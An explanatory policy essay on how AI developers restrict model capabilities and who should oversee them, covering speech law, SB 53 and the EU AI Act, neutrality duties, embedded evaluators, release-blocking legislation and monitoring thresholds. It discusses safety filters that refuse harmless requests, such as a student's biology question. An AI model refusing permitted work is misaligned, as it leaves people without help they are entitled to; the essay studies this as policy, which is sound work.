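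The free-speech claim is stronger for a model's political opinions than for its ability to write an exploit, because that ability is more like a machine's function than a newspaper's choice of articles. In a 2025 lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. No appeal court appears to have settled that question, or whether a safety classifier gets the same protection as the model's own words. Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic doesn't settle either question, because her free-speech finding concerned retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government.

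A user might have a claim if officials had pressed a developer to block a subject, but it would be hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away people who said that officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts, because they couldn't tie the removals closely enough to the pressure. According to SpeechMap, a claim over Fable 5 would be even harder to prove, since Anthropic negotiated the model's return with the Commerce Department in private. The public would see the same filter whether officials had asked for nothing on biology, been satisfied with the existing filter, or made demands that it already met.

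SpeechMap also claims that Anthropic can no longer loosen the cyber filters that the government approved. This seems too strong, because Fable 5.1 allowed some searching for vulnerabilities two months later, though perhaps with officials' agreement.

### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on the model's use. The largest developers must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

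Fable 5's limit on AI development probably met SB 53's rule about restrictions, even in its hidden form, because Anthropic described it in the system card. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell users when a particular answer is weaker, report how many harmless requests a filter blocks, or hear appeals. It also may not cover a decision to cut off one customer, because that isn't a general restriction.

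The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them. The documents must include the model's acceptable-use policy and should tell businesses enough to understand its capabilities and limitations. According to a summary by Tom's Hardware, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers, not to users such as a student whose question about mitochondria is blocked. No court appears to have decided how precisely a developer must describe a safety classifier under either law.

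SpeechMap goes further, proposing that developers label every refusal, give a reason, name the model that answered and publish refusal rates by topic. It would also make government demands public. Developers may object that detailed notices help attackers work out what a filter blocks, as Anthropic argued about its hidden limit. That is a reasonable argument against disclosing exactly which words triggered a block, but overall refusal rates for a topic would help an attacker very little.

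### A duty to treat customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in January 2026, propose that Congress impose a neutrality duty on companies that sell access to models. Under this duty, a provider couldn't unreasonably discriminate between similarly situated customers in price, speed, access or quality. English courts have held innkeepers to a similar duty since at least the fourteenth century, and American law has applied it to railways and telephone companies.

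The sample law would also stop a provider from favouring companies it has invested in when computing power is scarce, or from using a customer's confidential information to compete with that customer. Providers would have to publish their policies on denying service. They could still refuse to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries and act against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity.

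Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the Windsurf cut-off. The rule might also have applied to two other cut-offs that Brookings describes. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the programming tool Cursor.

The duty would limit filters much less. A biology classifier that blocks the same question from a drug company's chemist and a student treats them alike. Project Glasswing favoured some software makers over others, but Anthropic could probably justify that as protection against malicious activity. Fable's limit on AI development is the hardest case, because training a competing model is neither malicious nor illegal. The limit applied to every customer, but Anthropic's own researchers could use the model without it.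 The proposal is meant to cover a provider's own uses too, so a court might have to decide whether those researchers and a competitor's are similarly situated.

Brookings supports a rule of this kind but doubts that Congress will pass one soon. It also points out that cutting off a rival only works if the rival has no alternative, and that in March 2026 software companies could choose among several comparable American models and cheap Chinese ones. That was before Mythos Preview, when the best models were closer in capability.

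If a neutrality duty meant that every selective release risked a lawsuit, a cautious developer might comply by withholding the model from everyone. In April, that would have left the makers of Windows and Firefox without the model they used to find flaws.

### Who can say no, and who can say yes

Other proposals would spread control among more people. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that building, checking and stopping a frontier model are separate powers, and that nothing currently connects the people who hold them. Developers build and decide, evaluators can warn but can't stop anything, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders.

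They propose three measures. A named person would own each consequential decision, with a record of who challenged it beforehand and what happened to the challenge. An outside supervisor would have authority to stop a project. Each laboratory would also publish two "clocks", showing how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If a company built a model in three months and needed five to check it, outsiders could see that checking was falling behind.

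For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories only to publish this information, which any laboratory could do alone. Contracts and laws would come later. The researchers looked at fifty older safeguards, such as football referees and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that nearly all had begun as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

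A person named as responsible for a decision may protect themselves by refusing everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this risk and compare it to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by what the responsible person knew and how that person responded to warnings, not by the outcome alone. For capability restrictions, the same record should also name whoever decided on the restriction. Nobody is likely to trace a delayed cancer study to the person who set the biology filter, although the person who releases a dangerous model may end up in the newspapers.

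Wang (2026), who works for a Toronto company, argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the organisations that use models should have more authority. In Wang's view, a developer knows its model best but knows little about a customer's legal duties, contracts or internal approvals. When a bank's AI agent is about to move money, Wang thinks the bank should have the final word because it will answer for the result. Wang describes giving the developer the final word as "authority without consequence".

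This is sensible for a bank transfer. It helps less with restrictions in biology and hacking, where the bank or laboratory using the model would bear only a small part of the harm if something went badly wrong. Wang accepts that developers should keep strong control over the most dangerous capabilities. The Pentagon made a similar case against Anthropic, claiming final authority over its own operations, but people it watched by mistake would also have borne the consequences.

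### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

Some outside review has already begun. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk staff. According to NDTV, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what was removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has less freedom because it needs the company's approval to publish.

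Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had attacked the idea of embedded evaluators a month earlier. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also expected that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk would sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. He instead compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

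METR's right to publish partly answers this objection, because an evaluator that can report an unflattering finding is more useful than one that needs permission first. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and neither company has to obey them.

METR's arrangement also focuses more on whether Anthropic's models are too dangerous than on whether its restrictions are too broad. METR can't access customer data, so it can't check how many blocked conversations came from ordinary scientists. Anthropic could give an evaluator a sample of those conversations with identifying details removed, but security teams and drug companies would have good reason to worry about what remained.

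### A public power to block releases

On 30 November Amodei called for legislation that would take some of these decisions away from companies. In June he had asked for mandatory tests of risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a broader law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on models that improve their successors, and a rule tying progress in capability to progress in safety.

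Government agencies or licensed outside firms would run the tests. According to the Greek trade outlet InfoCom, the authorities could block a model that failed, and also stop its training or internal use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm their models caused.

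On the same day, Sam Altman published an essay with Greg Brockman and OpenAI that proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman called this "a high-level idea" and said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. His essay focuses on standards shared by developers and gives a public authority a less clear role than Amodei's does.

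Some politicians think neither proposal goes nearly far enough. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects both a ban and a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

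Other critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, but argued in September that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, which wanted the government to require tests the company already ran. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute also believes many of the safety concerns are sincere, but he told Tom's Hardware that the leading companies are vulnerable to cheaper models. He prefers public rules such as the AI Act, together with competition rules that make it easier for customers to switch.

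The suspicion is reasonable, because a fixed cost of testing is easier for Anthropic to pay than for a start-up. But a company looking for a shield wouldn't normally ask to remain liable after passing the tests, or invite 50 states to write stricter rules, as the November proposal does. Lawmakers could reduce the remaining problem by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier. They would also have to keep the companies' own experts from writing the tests alone, which may be difficult because so many of the experts work at those companies.

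Republicans in Congress have shown little interest in such a law. Stanton reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

A law of this kind would still let an agency impose restrictions but not lift them. The agency could stop Anthropic from releasing a model, but it couldn't make Anthropic answer a virologist's question. Giving it that power would be risky, since officials might force a company to release something dangerous. A milder law could let the agency review a restriction and publish its opinion, or require developers to state when a restriction will end. The virologist could then cite the opinion or the end date when asking for access.

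### Release is also a decision made for everyone

An important reply to critics of private restrictions is that a company that releases a dangerous capability also imposes its judgement on people who had no say. If a developer publishes a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, the patients haven't agreed to that risk. The developer can later lift a restriction, but it can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

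An example with invented numbers shows how delaying a release can be worthwhile. Suppose a new capability has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage and a 90% chance of bringing $5 million of benefit. If the developer releases it permanently now, the expected result is 0.9 × $5 million − 0.1 × $100 million, a loss of $5.5 million. If the developer instead waits three months at a cost of $1 million, learns whether the capability is dangerous, and releases it only if it is harmless, the expected gain is $3.5 million.

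Now suppose the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after $5 million of damage. The expected gain from releasing it immediately is then 0.9 × $5 million − 0.1 × $5 million, or $4 million, which is slightly better than waiting. So the reply is strongest for open-weight models and for capabilities that could do enormous harm before anyone noticed, and weaker for a hosted model whose misuse the developer would detect quickly. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours in June, although that couldn't have undone an attack already carried out.

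The reply also depends on the developer learning something while it waits, because if nobody tests anything in the meantime, the restriction only postpones the decision. OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 during the staged release, and Glasswing's members fixed flaws.

Restrictions can also do permanent harm, though usually much less than an epidemic would. If Anthropic restores a biologist's access in September, the biologist still can't recover the research time lost over the summer, and a patient who needed the resulting treatment in August may not have been able to wait.
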